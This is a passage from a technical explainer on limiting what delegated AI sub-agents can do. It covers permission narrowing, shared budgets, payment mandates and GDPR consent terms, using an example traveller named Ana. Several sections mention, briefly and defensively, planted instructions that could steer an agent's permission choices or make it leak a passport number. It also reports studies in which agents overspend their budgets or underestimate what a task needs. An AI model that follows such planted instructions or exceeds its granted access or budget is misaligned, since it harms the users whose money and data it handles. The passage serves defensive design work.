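Zhang's Agent libOS also requires two permissions, but its second one applies to a single task, while Rampalli's ceiling applies to every agent in a deployment. The ceiling is meant to help when an attacker takes over the orchestrator, which could then give all its children the broadest mandate it has. The ceiling would still block them, provided the code that checks it runs somewhere the orchestrator can't change.

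Rampalli's token contains the full mandate but only a hash of the ceiling. A gateway can evaluate a full policy straight away, but including it makes the token longer and lets every recipient read it. A hash is short and reveals almost nothing, but the gateway needs its own copy of the ceiling, which it checks against the hash to confirm that it has the version the token refers to. After the operator changes the ceiling, the draft lets gateways accept tokens with the previous hash for a grace period. Otherwise, any change to the ceiling would immediately invalidate every token already in use.

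PEDIGREE recommends Cedar, Amazon's language for access policies, for the mandate. A policy for the flight agent might include:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"bookFlight", resource)
  when { resource.price <= 900 };

forbid (principal, action, resource)
  when { !resource.refundable && !context.anaApproved };
```

In Cedar, a `forbid` rule overrides any `permit` rule, and an action that no rule permits is refused. This suits the narrowing rule because a parent can add prohibitions without rewriting the permissions. Ana's approval is harder to represent, because the value of `anaApproved` has to come from the software that asked her and should apply to one particular fare. If the flight agent's model could set the value, it could approve its own purchase. The fare's refundability has to come from the airline for the same reason.

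A child's mandate is narrower than its parent's if the parent's permits every action on every resource that the child's permits. Nobody can test every combination, but an analysis program can convert both mandates into logical formulas and search for a counterexample, a request that the child's mandate would allow and the parent's would not. If the program establishes that no counterexample exists, it has proved that the child's mandate is narrower. Rampalli's draft requires such a proof for mandates written in Cedar, and the proof can accompany the token. The draft also accepts two other policy languages but doesn't require a proof for them.

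This allows more flexible rules than Niyikiza's fixed types, but the checking service has to trust a much more complicated program. PEDIGREE is also at an early stage. For instance, the draft fills its list of parents with token numbers but has the checking service compare that list with agents' names.

### Who chooses the child's scope?

Even a perfectly enforced limit is of little use if the parent agent gave its sub-agent too much access to begin with. A developer can set a scope in advance for each type of sub-agent, such as search-only access for every price-check agent. This scope is predictable, and a colleague can review it before anyone uses the system. But it has to cover every task that type of agent might get, so developers tend to make it broad. For example, if some price checks involve hotels, a developer may give every price-check agent access to hotel search.

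The orchestrating model has the details of the particular task, so it can fit permissions to it more closely, although it may choose badly. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents often granted permissions that a task didn't need and left out ones that it did. Prompt injection can also influence the choice, so it is safer to let the model choose only within limits that other code enforces.

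*From Procedures to Permissions* reports on models trained to choose better scopes. Ordinary training data is poorly suited to this because a record of a successful task shows which files a sub-agent opened but not which ones it needed. The paper takes the missing information from Agent Skills, packages of instructions and files that show an agent how to do a particular kind of work. If a skill's third step converts one spreadsheet with one program, a sub-agent doing that step needs only those two things.

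The researchers had a language model, GLM-5.2, turn skills into practice tasks with step-by-step procedures. The same model then carried out each task by delegating steps to sub-agents, and it had to specify which tools and files each sub-agent could use. The software enforced these choices, so a sub-agent without a necessary file could fail. A separate run of GLM-5.2 judged the results without seeing the procedure. Of 4,413 recorded attempts, 2,871 passed and became training examples. The researchers removed the procedures from these examples so that the trained model would have to work out the permissions from the task alone.

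Researchers trained two versions of the open-weight model Qwen3.5 and tested them on ClawArena-Team, a benchmark in which a main agent must create and manage sub-agents. On this benchmark, precision falls when the main agent grants access that a subtask doesn't need.

| | Larger model, before | Larger model, after | Smaller model, before | Smaller model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of tool permissions | 59.9% | 73.3% | 48.1% | 57.3% |
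| Precision of file permissions | 35.4% | 59.5% | 21.7% | 43.9% |
| Tasks completed | 45.0% | 56.6% | 38.8% | 45.0% |

Completion rose along with precision, which is evidence against the worry that tighter permissions make sub-agents fail. The researchers also trained the larger model on equal amounts of data from two other projects, one on collaboration between agents and one on tool use. Its file precision fell to 22.4% and 24.1%, well below its starting level. General training for agent work seems to have made it worse at limiting access.

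The researchers then tested their method with parts removed. When they left the permission choices out of the training examples, file precision fell to 27.0% and completion to 40.7%, both worse than with no training. When they kept the failed attempts in the data, file precision was 30.5%. Without the step-by-step procedures, file precision was 38.3%, only slightly above the untrained model. The gain therefore depended on good examples of permission choices, not just on more practice at delegating.

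In one task, a main agent had to decide whether satellite images supported a reported boundary change. The untrained model gave its image analyst a whole folder and three tools, two of them for searching. The trained model gave its analyst two images, one information file and a tool for reading. The trained model completed all five rounds, and the untrained model completed four.

These results come from one benchmark and two fairly small models. The model that produced the attempts also judged them. GPT-6 Sol agreed with 91 of 100 sampled decisions, but two models can make the same mistakes. Even after training, the larger model's file precision was under 60%, so a learned component would still need a separate check that it never grants more than the parent has. Even with that check, it could give a child permissions the child doesn't need.

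### AAuth's case against a subset rule

PEDIGREE's comparison with rival designs says that AAuth, a protocol by OAuth 2.0 editor Dick Hardt, "explicitly rejected" scope narrowing. Rampalli cites an appendix in the April version of Hardt (2026), *AAuth Protocol*. A later version, dated 25 September, has no appendix with that number, but it does say that authority further down a chain need not be a subset of the authority above it.

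Hardt concludes that a strict subset rule would block legitimate chains. Hardt's example is a flight-booking service that calls a payment processor. The service needs permission to charge a card, "an operation the user and original agent could never perform directly". Under a strict subset rule, it couldn't get this permission, because neither Ana nor her flight agent has it to pass on.

AAuth relies instead on a person server, a service that represents the user and decides on each request. Ana approves a "mission", a description of the task in ordinary text. The person server can then compare each request with the mission, the agent's stated reason and the agent's earlier actions. Hardt argues that a policy engine can check whether an agent has a certain scope, but not whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. He also says that earlier attempts at machine-readable permissions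 across organisations did not scale because the parties had to agree on what every permission meant. One of his examples is the OAuth extension on which Niyikiza's tokens are based.

The payment example is correct, but the booking service is using its own authority. When Ana's agent asks for a ticket, the service collects the money under its own contract with the processor. Ana has not delegated the power to charge cards, so the narrowing rule doesn't apply to it. The service is more like a set-user-ID program, which does a job for callers who lack its permissions. It could become a confused deputy and charge the wrong card. A subset rule wouldn't prevent that, but a person server that checks each request might.

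AAuth comes much closer to narrowing sub-agents' permissions than Rampalli's table suggests. A sub-agent has to request access from the person server through its parent. The server evaluates the parent's own grant, so anything beyond what the user has approved needs fresh consent. Hardt writes that the parent "can refuse, attenuate, or rate-limit", but AAuth doesn't require it to, so a sub-agent can still receive everything its parent has. Rampalli's table also lists AAuth as having no identities for sub-agents, which is out of date because the September version gives each one its own name and key.

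AAuth is stricter than PEDIGREE in that a sub-agent may not have sub-agents of its own. The flight agent couldn't start the price-check agent. The orchestrator would have to start it, or the price-check agent would have to be an independent agent with its own grant. AAuth does narrow how long access lasts, because access further down a chain of services can't outlast the token that led to it.

Agreeing on what permissions mean is hard, but less so for tools than for permissions in general, because a tool's description already names its arguments. An orchestrator that can call `book_flight` therefore knows which arguments it could restrict. Two airlines may still use different names for the same argument, and neither may have one that corresponds to a limit such as "for work".

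AAuth has its own drawbacks. The person server has to be available whenever an agent needs new access, and the requests it receives reveal which services Ana's agents use. Hardt allows Ana, an automated system or another AI agent to make the decision. Ana may tire of answering, and an AI supervisor could misjudge a request much as the first agent did. The blog post *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, which discusses an earlier version, objects that a mission is still mainly text and "not a portable authority model". The mission can include a list of approved tools, but Hardt describes this list as a record of what the person agreed to, because nobody outside the agent can observe which local tools it uses.

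The two approaches can work together. Suppose Ana's trip is cancelled while the flight agent is still working. Its token would still permit an $850 refundable ticket to Oslo, and every narrowing check would pass. A person server with a record of the cancellation could refuse the purchase. If the server instead approved a $2,000 ticket by mistake, the $900 limit in the token would block the purchase.

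## How can a budget be shared among sub-agents without being overspent?

The $900 limit in the flight agent's token would block a $2,000 ticket but not three $800 tickets, because the airline compares each price with the limit separately. To cap the total, some program has to record what the agent has already spent.

An orchestrator has to keep track of how much of its budget it has already given out. If the flight and hotel agents each have a $1,500 ceiling, neither exceeds its parent's limit, but together they can spend $3,000. The orchestrator doesn't have to track permissions this way, because sharing a permission doesn't use it up. It could let the flight agent, the hotel agent and twenty others all see Ana's travel dates, and still be able to give the same permission to more agents.

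Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, recount a case from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system got stuck asking for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, found smaller losses in 63 confirmed reports of overspending from the GitHub pages of 21 agent projects, the most severe of which cost one user about $2,150. Khan chose projects partly because they had such reports, so the catalogue shows that overspending recurs but not how common it is.

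A budget can cover several things, and a parent can't pass them all on in the same way:

| Budgeted item | How a parent passes it on |
|---|---|
| Model tokens, money, tool calls | It divides the amount, since every use reduces what is left |
| Number of sub-agents | It divides the number, since a separate limit for each parent multiplies with depth |
| Depth | It gives each child one level fewer |
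| Deadline | It gives each child the same deadline or an earlier one |

A deadline behaves like a permission, because two agents that both stop at six o'clock finish no later than one.

### Budget conservation

For anything that a parent has to divide, the rule is:

```
parent's own use + budgets given to its children  ≤  parent's budget
```

This is budget conservation. It applies at every parent and to each item separately, so spare model tokens can't pay for a ticket.

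The delegation record shown earlier gave each booking agent 150,000 of Ana's 400,000 model tokens. Suppose the orchestrator expects the flight search to be harder and divides them again:

```
orchestrator:   40,000 own use + 200,000 flights + 160,000 hotels = 400,000
flight agent:  150,000 own use +  50,000 price check              = 200,000
```

The price-check agent's 50,000 comes out of the flight agent's 200,000, so the orchestrator's sum doesn't change. If every parent follows the rule, the total stays within 400,000 however long the chain gets.

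Suppose the price-check agent crashes after using 30,000 of its 50,000 tokens. Those 30,000 can't be recovered, but once the flight agent knows the child has really stopped, it can take back the other 20,000 and use them for another attempt. If the new attempt needs a full 50,000, the flight agent has to add 30,000 from its own share. A runtime that gave every attempt a fresh 50,000 would break the rule, and four attempts could use as much as the flight agent's whole budget.

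A sub-agent can also return unspent budget to the orchestrator. If the hotel agent finishes after using 110,000 tokens, it returns the remaining 50,000, which the orchestrator may pass to the flight agent. The runtime has to deduct those tokens from the hotel agent's balance in the same step as the return, or both agents could spend them.

### How Agent Contracts divides a budget

In Ye and Tan's framework, a contract defines an agent's inputs, outputs, tools, resource limits and duration, and the conditions under which it succeeds or must stop. An orchestrator can issue subcontracts to its workers, but the resources allocated in those subcontracts must not add up to more than the orchestrator's own.

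Before dividing a budget, the orchestrator holds back a reserve, typically 10 to 15%, for coordination and surprises. A 10% reserve from Ana's tokens is 40,000, which leaves 360,000. The orchestrator can divide these by estimated difficulty. Weights of 5 for flights and 4 for hotels give the 200,000 and 160,000 above. If it can't estimate difficulty, it can give each agent 180,000. It can also ask the agents what they need and cap their requests so that none claims too much. When an agent finishes, its unused tokens go into the reserve, so the hotel agent's leftover 50,000 would bring the reserve to 90,000.

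The framework shows each agent its remaining budget. A monitor outside the agent adds up usage after every action and halts the agent if it reaches its limit. The monitor receives a model call's usage only when the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not an overrun within the current one.

Ye and Tan tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite models. In the largest experiment, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems while another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract that allowed 50,000 model tokens and three rounds, the pair used 3,461 tokens on average. Without a contract, and with up to six rounds, they used 34,606. The share of problems solved was lower with the contract, at 52.9% compared with 60.0%. This difference could be chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The token limit itself may explain little of the saving,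 because the contracted agents were allowed half as many rounds and saw their remaining budget in the prompt, and the average run without a contract was already under 50,000 tokens.

To test delegation, Ye and Tan gave 50 research topics to a chain of three agents that shared a budget of 100,000 tokens. They report zero conservation violations, meaning the budgets handed out never added up to more than the total. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. A reserve of 10 to 15% of the total would not have covered this 16,000-token overrun, so an orchestrator that relies on this kind of monitor needs a bigger reserve or smaller calls.

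The two remaining experiments used single agents. On 24 crisis-communication tasks, contracts cut token use by 23% with no significant difference in quality, and one agent without a contract got stuck in a loop and never submitted anything. On 50 logic puzzles, agents with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning solved 70%, compared with 86% for agents with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning. But 26% of the 30-second runs timed out, so the deadline probably caused most of their failures.

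### Checking the plan before any model runs

A monitor can stop an agent only after it has spent something. Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, add a check of the whole plan before the first model call. In their code-writing system, the software draws up a graph of the agents it intends to start and goes through it once, comparing the budgets at each parent. It refuses the plan if the children's budgets plus the parent's own cost exceed the parent's budget on any of six counts. Their example looks like this:

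| | Iterations | Tool calls | Model tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Researcher | 15 | 50 | 100,000 | 120 | 2 | 1 |
| Coder | 5 | 15 | 10,000 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Tester | 10 | 35 | 50,000 | 60 | 2 | 1 |
| All three children | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |

The children's totals fit, but they use all 30 iterations and all 100 tool calls. The orchestrator couldn't take any turns itself without breaking the rule, so the example seems to leave out the orchestrator's own usage. This mistake is easy to make, and a program should catch it.

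Talluri and colleagues prove that a plan which passes the check stays within the top budget if every tool call has a fixed, known cost. If costs vary, as they do when the length of a model's output varies, the guarantee covers only the expected total, and a single run can exceed the budget. The system therefore also keeps a running count of spending as the agents work, and deducts retries from the parent's budget.

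The tests give stronger evidence that the check is fast than that it controls spending in real work. Each update of the running count took 0.65 microseconds. In a simplified test environment, the system completed all five of its multi-agent pipelines, two of them with deliberate failures, using about 6,000 model tokens each. Talluri and colleagues left full runs on SWE-bench, a standard set of real coding problems, for later. They also describe Agent Contracts as enforcing conservation only at runtime, whereas Ye and Tan say it does so when the orchestrator allocates the budgets. The advance over Agent Contracts is therefore smaller than Talluri and colleagues' description suggests, though checking a whole plan at once can catch a bad division several levels down before the levels above use any of their budget.

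### Three children and one counter

Even when a plan's sums are correct, sub-agents running at the same time can overspend the budget. Suppose three sub-agents share one counter. Each checks the balance, makes its model call, and records the cost when the call returns. If all three check before any has recorded a cost, they all see the full balance and go ahead.

Khan reproduced this with Claude Haiku 4.5. In the versions below, each call cost $0.00023, so a cap of $0.0006 covered two calls but not three. The more careful versions reserved an estimated $0.00031 before each call.

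| Version | Cap | Children that ran | Runs that overspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter, no lock | $0.0006 | 3 of 3 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock | $0.0006 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | $0.0006 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | $0.0010 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 30 |

A lock makes the agents take turns, so that each one checks the balance and reserves its estimated cost before the next one checks. In the split version with the lower cap, each child got $0.0002, which was less than the estimate, so the program refused all three calls. Khan used a setting that makes the model's output almost identical each time, so the 30 runs are close to one run repeated. They show that the fault exists, but not how often it would occur in practice.

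Khan's own solution uses a feature of the programming language Rust. A budget is an affine value, which a program can use at most once. Splitting it destroys the original. In simplified form:

```
(flight, rest) = trip.split(900, 600)
(hotel, own)   = rest.split(500, 100)

trip.spend(50)     rejected: trip no longer exists
flight.clone()     rejected: a budget has no copy operation
```

The compiler reports the last two lines as errors, so the developer can't build a program that contains them. A correct lock gives the same protection, but a developer can forget to use it. Khan found that for a single agent, a four-line Python counter does just as well. Eleven of the 110 entries in the full catalogue, which also includes feature requests and known gaps, involve several child agents spending at once.

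The type prevents double spending, and ordinary arithmetic enforces the cap. Like Agent libOS, the software reserves a high estimate before each call and corrects it afterwards. With the default settings, it reserves four to six times the actual cost, so it can refuse work that the budget would have covered. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05, it carried out 22 and refused 18, and the final bill was $0.0404. More exact estimates add about one to two seconds to each call. The estimate fails for models that reason at length before answering, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover. The guarantee holds only within one Rust program, and most projects in the catalogue use Python.

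### Why a signed token can't keep a running total

Ana's money passes through programs at several companies, and no compiler checks them together. The programs can send each other a signed token, but its signature proves only what somebody authorised, not what the agents have spent since. If the flight agent presents its $900 token to two booking services, each can verify the signature and sell it an $800 ticket, because neither knows about the other sale.

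Narrowing each token doesn't prevent sub-agents from overspending a shared budget. The flight agent could give two sub-agents a $700 token each. Each token has a lower limit than the flight agent's own, but together they allow $1,400 of spending, which exceeds that limit.

One component has to track how much of the budget has been used, and every use has to go through it. For money, this could be the payment service; for model tokens, a proxy between the agents and the model provider; and for the number of sub-agents, the runtime that starts them. The agent's own model is a poor choice because it can miscount or follow a planted instruction.

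AIP, a draft protocol for agent identity and delegation, leaves the runtime to add up what all the agents spend. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, explain that AIP tokens have a `budget_usd` field, which can shrink along the delegation chain. The field sets a ceiling for each token and is not a running balance. A developer who mistook it for a shared balance would recreate the $3,000 problem.

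### Lost replies and broken networks

Keeping a central count of purchases works as long as the count is accurate. Zhu and Wang examine what goes wrong when it isn't. Suppose Ana allows two purchases, and the orchestrator assigns one to the hotel agent and one to the flight agent. The hotel agent books a room. The flight agent sends its payment, but the reply gets lost. After a minute, the orchestrator assumes the flight agent has failed and reassigns its purchase to a replacement, which buys a ticket. Then the original payment goes through. Ana has paid for three purchases instead of two, even though the orchestrator divided the budget correctly each time.

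A longer wait wouldn't help, because a payment that never happened looks exactly like one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang therefore never return money because of a timeout. In their protocol, the flight agent's purchase would go like this:

1. The software sets aside $900, the most the purchase can cost, and links it to this one purchase in a record that survives a crash.
2. It moves the $900 into quarantine and signs a permit. The payment gateway accepts the purchase only with that permit, and treats a repeated request as the same purchase.
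3. If a receipt for $850 arrives, the software records $850 as spent and releases $50.
4. If no receipt arrives, the $900 stays in quarantine. The software can release it only if the gateway certifies that the purchase didn't happen and that it will refuse the old request from now on. Otherwise the operator can write the money off, and nobody can spend it again.

At every moment, all the money has to be somewhere. If the hotel has cost $500 and the airline hasn't replied, Ana's budget looks like this:

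```
available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + spent + written off = issued
  $100    +    $0      +    $0    +    $900     + $500  +     $0      = $1,500
```

The same accounting applies to an agent with two parents, such as the currency-conversion agent that the flight and hotel agents share. It may combine the two budgets it receives only if they are separate parts of the original budget. If both include the same $100, adding them would count that money twice.

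Zhu and Wang also prove that no design of this kind can let two disconnected agents each draw on the same unassigned money and also guarantee that it won't be spent twice. Suppose a network failure separates the flight agent from the hotel agent while $100 remains unassigned. If each agent is allowed to spend that money after checking only its local records, both might spend it, since neither can see the other's purchase. To prevent this, a system can assign the $100 to one of them in advance or make both wait for the network.

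The drawback is that money can get stuck. The protocol also needs a gateway that recognises repeated requests, can report the status of earlier ones and never charges more than the reserved maximum, and agents must have no other way to pay. If an airline offers none of this, Ana's $900 could stay in quarantine permanently.

The evidence comes from small models and tests on one computer. An exhaustive search of a simplified version covered 16,592 distinct states and found no violation. Zhu and Wang then ran ten scenarios with real databases, killing processes nine times at moments when a crash was likely to cause trouble, and the budget was never overspent. When they put the timeout refund back in, their checker detected the overspending. The database tests didn't include moving budgets between separate stores or combining them, and none of the tests used a language model or a live payment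 service.

### Do models keep to a budget in their prompt?

These mechanisms matter partly because models don't reliably keep to a limit written in their instructions. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents a budget, a price for every tool, and an update on costs after each call. Strong models still often overspent because they repeated failed calls or explored unproductively. More advanced reasoning models complied better, but they became so cautious that they achieved much less than the budget allowed.

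One remedy is INTENT, a planner that runs outside the agent. Before each tool call, it simulates the rest of the agent's plan and adds up the prices, dividing each by the estimated chance that the call will work. A $2 search with a 50% chance therefore counts as $4. INTENT blocks the call if the agent can't afford it or if the projected total is too high for the remaining budget. In the paper's tests, this kept spending within the budget and let agents complete more tasks than the alternatives did.

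Open-weight models had similar trouble in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026). When the prompt explicitly stated a spending limit, most made fewer calls as the price rose but still systematically exceeded the limit. A version of Qwen3 came closest to staying within it, while Gemma often exceeded it even when a call cost more than $50. When the prompt only implied the costs, none of the models controlled how many calls they made.

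One explanation is that models can't accurately predict how much budget a task will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded agents doing puzzles, searches, coding and warehouse management with no budget limit. They then replayed each run to the same model, pausing after every turn to ask how much more it would need or whether the task had become impossible. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in all four settings. In all 20 combinations, the model's estimates were too low more often than too high. On runs that eventually failed, the models mostly still predicted success after using 60% of the budget, and they predicted failure only in the last fifth.

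This experiment measures forecasting, and a model that forecasts badly could still stop when told to. But an agent that expects to need 20,000 more tokens but needs 60,000 will start work it can't finish. The forecasts still had some use. When Lin and colleagues stopped runs that the model had declared impossible, they saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, while the success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning a small model improved its forecasts, but its predicted range still contained the actual token use at most 47% of the time.

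A running balance in the prompt, like the one Ye and Tan's agents saw, is easy to add. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a version that lists the used and remaining calls for each tool at every turn. Like any limit in a prompt, the balance can guide the agent's choices but can't stop the agent from exceeding its budget.

### Spending limits in products and payment mandates

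Ye and Tan compared eight widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. All of them could limit the number of steps and the running time, but none had a rule for dividing a budget among sub-agents. Developers can combine several other controls, most of which Khan describes:

| Control | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | Number of turns or steps | The cost of each step |
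| AgentGuard-style callbacks, LiteLLM proxy | Dollars, checked after each call | The call that crosses the limit |
| A provider's output cap | Length of one reply | The number of calls |
| Amazon Bedrock budget actions | Total for a session | Separate budgets for agents within it, and other providers |
| ATXP wallet | Money in the wallet | How the agents that share it divide it |

Khan ran a task that kept retrying, with a cap of $0.02, under five setups drawn from the first two rows. Each one overspent in all 30 runs, while the Rust version never did. The comparison is a little unfair to step limits, which aren't designed to count dollars, but Khan includes them because developers use them to control spending. In another test, step limits let spending reach almost 14 times the cap. The cost-tracking tools did better, stopping one call too late.

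For purchases, the limit can be attached to the payment itself. In the version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) that Google announced in September 2025, a user sets a limit by signing a mandate, which states what an agent may buy. A Cart Mandate approves particular items at a particular price, which would suit Ana's rule about non-refundable fares. An Intent Mandate sets conditions, such as a maximum price, for purchases the agent makes while the user is away. Ana could sign one for a refundable return flight to Oslo at up to $900.

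A mandate is still a signed document that software can copy. If the flight agent and its replacement both present Ana's mandate, somebody must have recorded the first purchase to refuse the second. And if she signs one mandate for a $900 flight and another for a $700 hotel, each purchase can be valid under its own mandate even though together they cost $1,600, exceeding her $1,500 budget. Only a payment service that also tracks her total spending against that budget would refuse the second purchase.

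## Can the terms of data consent travel with the data?

A payment service can refuse Ana's second purchase because all her money passes through it. Her passport number is harder to control because an agent can copy it, and once the carrier has it, the carrier can reuse it without contacting Ana's assistant. Her consent terms (the purposes, recipients and duration she has allowed) should therefore both stop agents from sending the number to the wrong place and specify what recipients may do with it. Software is much better at the first task than the second.

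### Permission to read and permission to use

An access check determines whether the flight agent may open Ana's profile, but not what it may do with the contents. The legal principle of purpose limitation covers how the agent may use them. Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process it in ways incompatible with those purposes.

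Software can check purposes too. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, trace the idea to "Hippocratic databases", which stored purpose and consent with the data and checked them at each access. In purpose-based access control, every request has a stated purpose, and the database compares it with the purposes for which the data was collected. This check is weak because the requester states the purpose. A payroll program states the same purpose every time, and a colleague can review it. An agent's model decides each step as it goes, so the purpose it states may be mistaken or come from a planted instruction.

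A purpose can also be too vague to limit anything. "Help Ana travel", for example, would cover almost any use of her data. ICO's *Tech futures*, a report by the UK's data-protection regulator, lists purposes "set too broadly" among the new risks of agents. The report dates from January 2026 and is explicitly not guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes.

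Guidance from Spain's data protection authority, AEPD, is more specific about memory. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) contrasts a single store, from which the agent picks what it needs, with a store divided by purpose, case and user. A single store might still hold Ana's passport number in spring, when another agent is filling in a form for a car-hire company. AEPD wants data for different purposes, at least, to be kept apart, so that credentials a user supplied for one can't turn up in another. It also warns that if one language model serves many purposes, its logs collect personal data from all of them.

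### What the GDPR requires at a handoff

The GDPR distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle it on a controller's behalf. For a work trip, Ana's employer is probably the controller, and the company that runs the travel assistant is its processor. The airline makes its own decisions about passenger data, so it is normally a controller too.

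A sub-agent is neither. According to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, AEPD treats agents as a technical means of processing, and responsibility stays with the organisations that use them. If the flight agent and the price-check agent both run on the travel company's servers, a handoff between them changes nobody's legal role, although it can still breach purpose limitation. But if another company runs the hotel agent, that company may be a sub-processor, and Article 28 sets three conditions:

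- The travel company needs the employer's written authorisation to engage the sub-processor. A general authorisation is enough, but the travel company must then announce each addition or replacement so that the employer can object.
- Its contract with the sub-processor must impose the same data-protection obligations that it has itself.
- If the sub-processor fails to meet them, the travel company remains fully liable to the employer.

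These rules work well for suppliers that change a few times a year. An orchestrator that finds a hotel agent in an online directory can't wait a fortnight for objections. It could instead choose from a list of companies the employer has already approved, which software can check like any other list of recipients. The legal roles still need to be worked out beforehand. Iglesias, in *AEPD Publishes Guidance On Agentic Artificial Intelligence From A Data Protection Perspective*, reports that these roles require specific analysis when agents use outside services, and that the controller must design and document the data flows.

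Article 7 of the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. Under Article 17, the controller must then erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A controller can't notify recipients if its agents kept no record of where they sent the data.

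Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data. An airline may need Ana's passport number to fulfil its contract with her or to comply with border rules, and it could keep the number even if she withdrew her consent. The record should therefore state the legal ground as well as Ana's wishes, or an agent might promise her a deletion that the airline is entitled to refuse.

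### A consent field for a passport number

The delegation record shown earlier had one line about consent: "passport number, to the carrier only, to issue this ticket". A fuller version might be:

```
CONSENT TERMS: passport number (invented example)

data:        the number only, not a scan of the passport
purpose:     issue Ana's Madrid-Oslo ticket
ground:      needed for the contract with the carrier
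recipients:  the carrier that issues the ticket,
             after Ana has chosen a fare
retention:   agents delete it once they have the ticket;
             carrier keeps it only as long as the law
             or the contract requires
onward:      border authorities, where the law requires;
             nobody else
withdrawal:  via the travel platform, reference 4417;
             no new disclosures, and every holder deletes
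             the number or gives its reason for keeping it
```

The condition "after Ana has chosen a fare" is included because an agent that fails with one company may try another. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska et al., 2026) reports on a workshop of 30 experts that considered a similar case, in which an agent shares a user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address. A flight agent that entered Ana's passport number at the start of each attempted booking could give it to three airlines and buy a ticket from only one.

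Jenkins and colleagues also note that a withdrawal of consent may not reach every agent, so one of them may carry on as if the consent still applied. Each agent can use a reference number to check the consent before it sends anything, but this does not affect copies that others already hold.

Code on the travel platform can check the data, the recipient and the timing before the number is sent, and can delete the agents' own copies. It can't monitor what the carrier does with the number afterwards, so enforcing the remaining terms depends on contracts, audits and the law.

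### Sticky policies

In 2002, Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner at IBM described a "sticky policy paradigm", in which the terms a person agreed to stay attached to their data as it moves within and between companies. A year later, Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall at Hewlett-Packard proposed a way to enforce it with encryption. For Ana, it would work roughly like this:

1. Her software encrypts the passport number, using the text of the consent terms as part of the encryption key.
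2. The encrypted number and the readable terms travel together. Agents can forward them but can't read the number.
3. The carrier sends the terms to a tracing authority, an independent service, and asks for the decryption key.
4. The authority checks whether the carrier meets the terms, records the request and issues the key. If somebody has changed the terms, the resulting key won't decrypt the number.

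The tracing authority can refuse later requests if Ana withdraws her consent, and it logs who opened the data. But once the carrier has decrypted the number, it can copy the number without the terms. The terms stay attached only while the data is encrypted or handled by software that follows them.

Step 2 may be the most useful part for agents. The flight agent can book a flight without knowing Ana's passport number. If it handles only an encrypted value, or a reference that the booking gateway replaces with the number, a planted instruction can't make the model reveal the number. This doesn't work for data the model has to reason about, such as Ana's calendar.

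The system that receives the terms must also interpret them reliably. In *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026), agents fetch data from several providers, and a language model checks each provider's policy as text. The paper acknowledges that this gives no formal guarantee of compliance. The checker uses the same model as the agents it audits, so both may make the same mistake. An attacker could also hide instructions in the policy.

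### How DelegateGuard decides

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, use a reference monitor to check data before it moves. Each agent holds a grant, which specifies a purpose, the data labels it may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further times it may delegate. For Ana's trip:

1. A trusted component called the adapter converts her request into a first grant. It uses a template for this type of task, and any new outside destination needs confirmation from the user or a rule set by the organisation.
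2. The software that connects to each data source labels the data. Ana's number gets the label `passport` from the profile service, and the model has no say in this.
3. The orchestrator asks the monitor to create a grant for the flight agent. The monitor applies the narrowing rule to the grant's purpose, labels, operations and destinations, and it requires a smaller delegation depth.
4. When the flight agent proposes to send something, the monitor checks that the agent holds the grant and that the purpose, operation, labels and destination all fall within it. It also checks that nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it.
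5. If Ana cancels the task, revocation cascades down from the first grant, so a worker that wakes up an hour later can't send anything.

Purposes are text strings with levels, such as `trip/flight/ticket`. The monitor accepts a purpose if it matches or extends the one in the grant, so `trip/flight/ticket/payment` would pass and `loyalty` would not. It compares only the strings and can't check whether an agent states its purpose truthfully, so the real restriction comes from the labels and destinations. To keep Ana's number out of a loyalty scheme, the operator would have to list the carrier's ticketing and loyalty services as separate destinations.

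The monitor also checks labels and destinations separately. If one grant covers the labels `passport` and `dates` and the destinations `ticketing` and `fare-search`, the flight agent may send the passport number to a fare-search site. Ana's orchestrator should therefore issue two grants:

| | Ticket grant | Search grant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | `trip/flight/ticket` | `trip/flight/search` |
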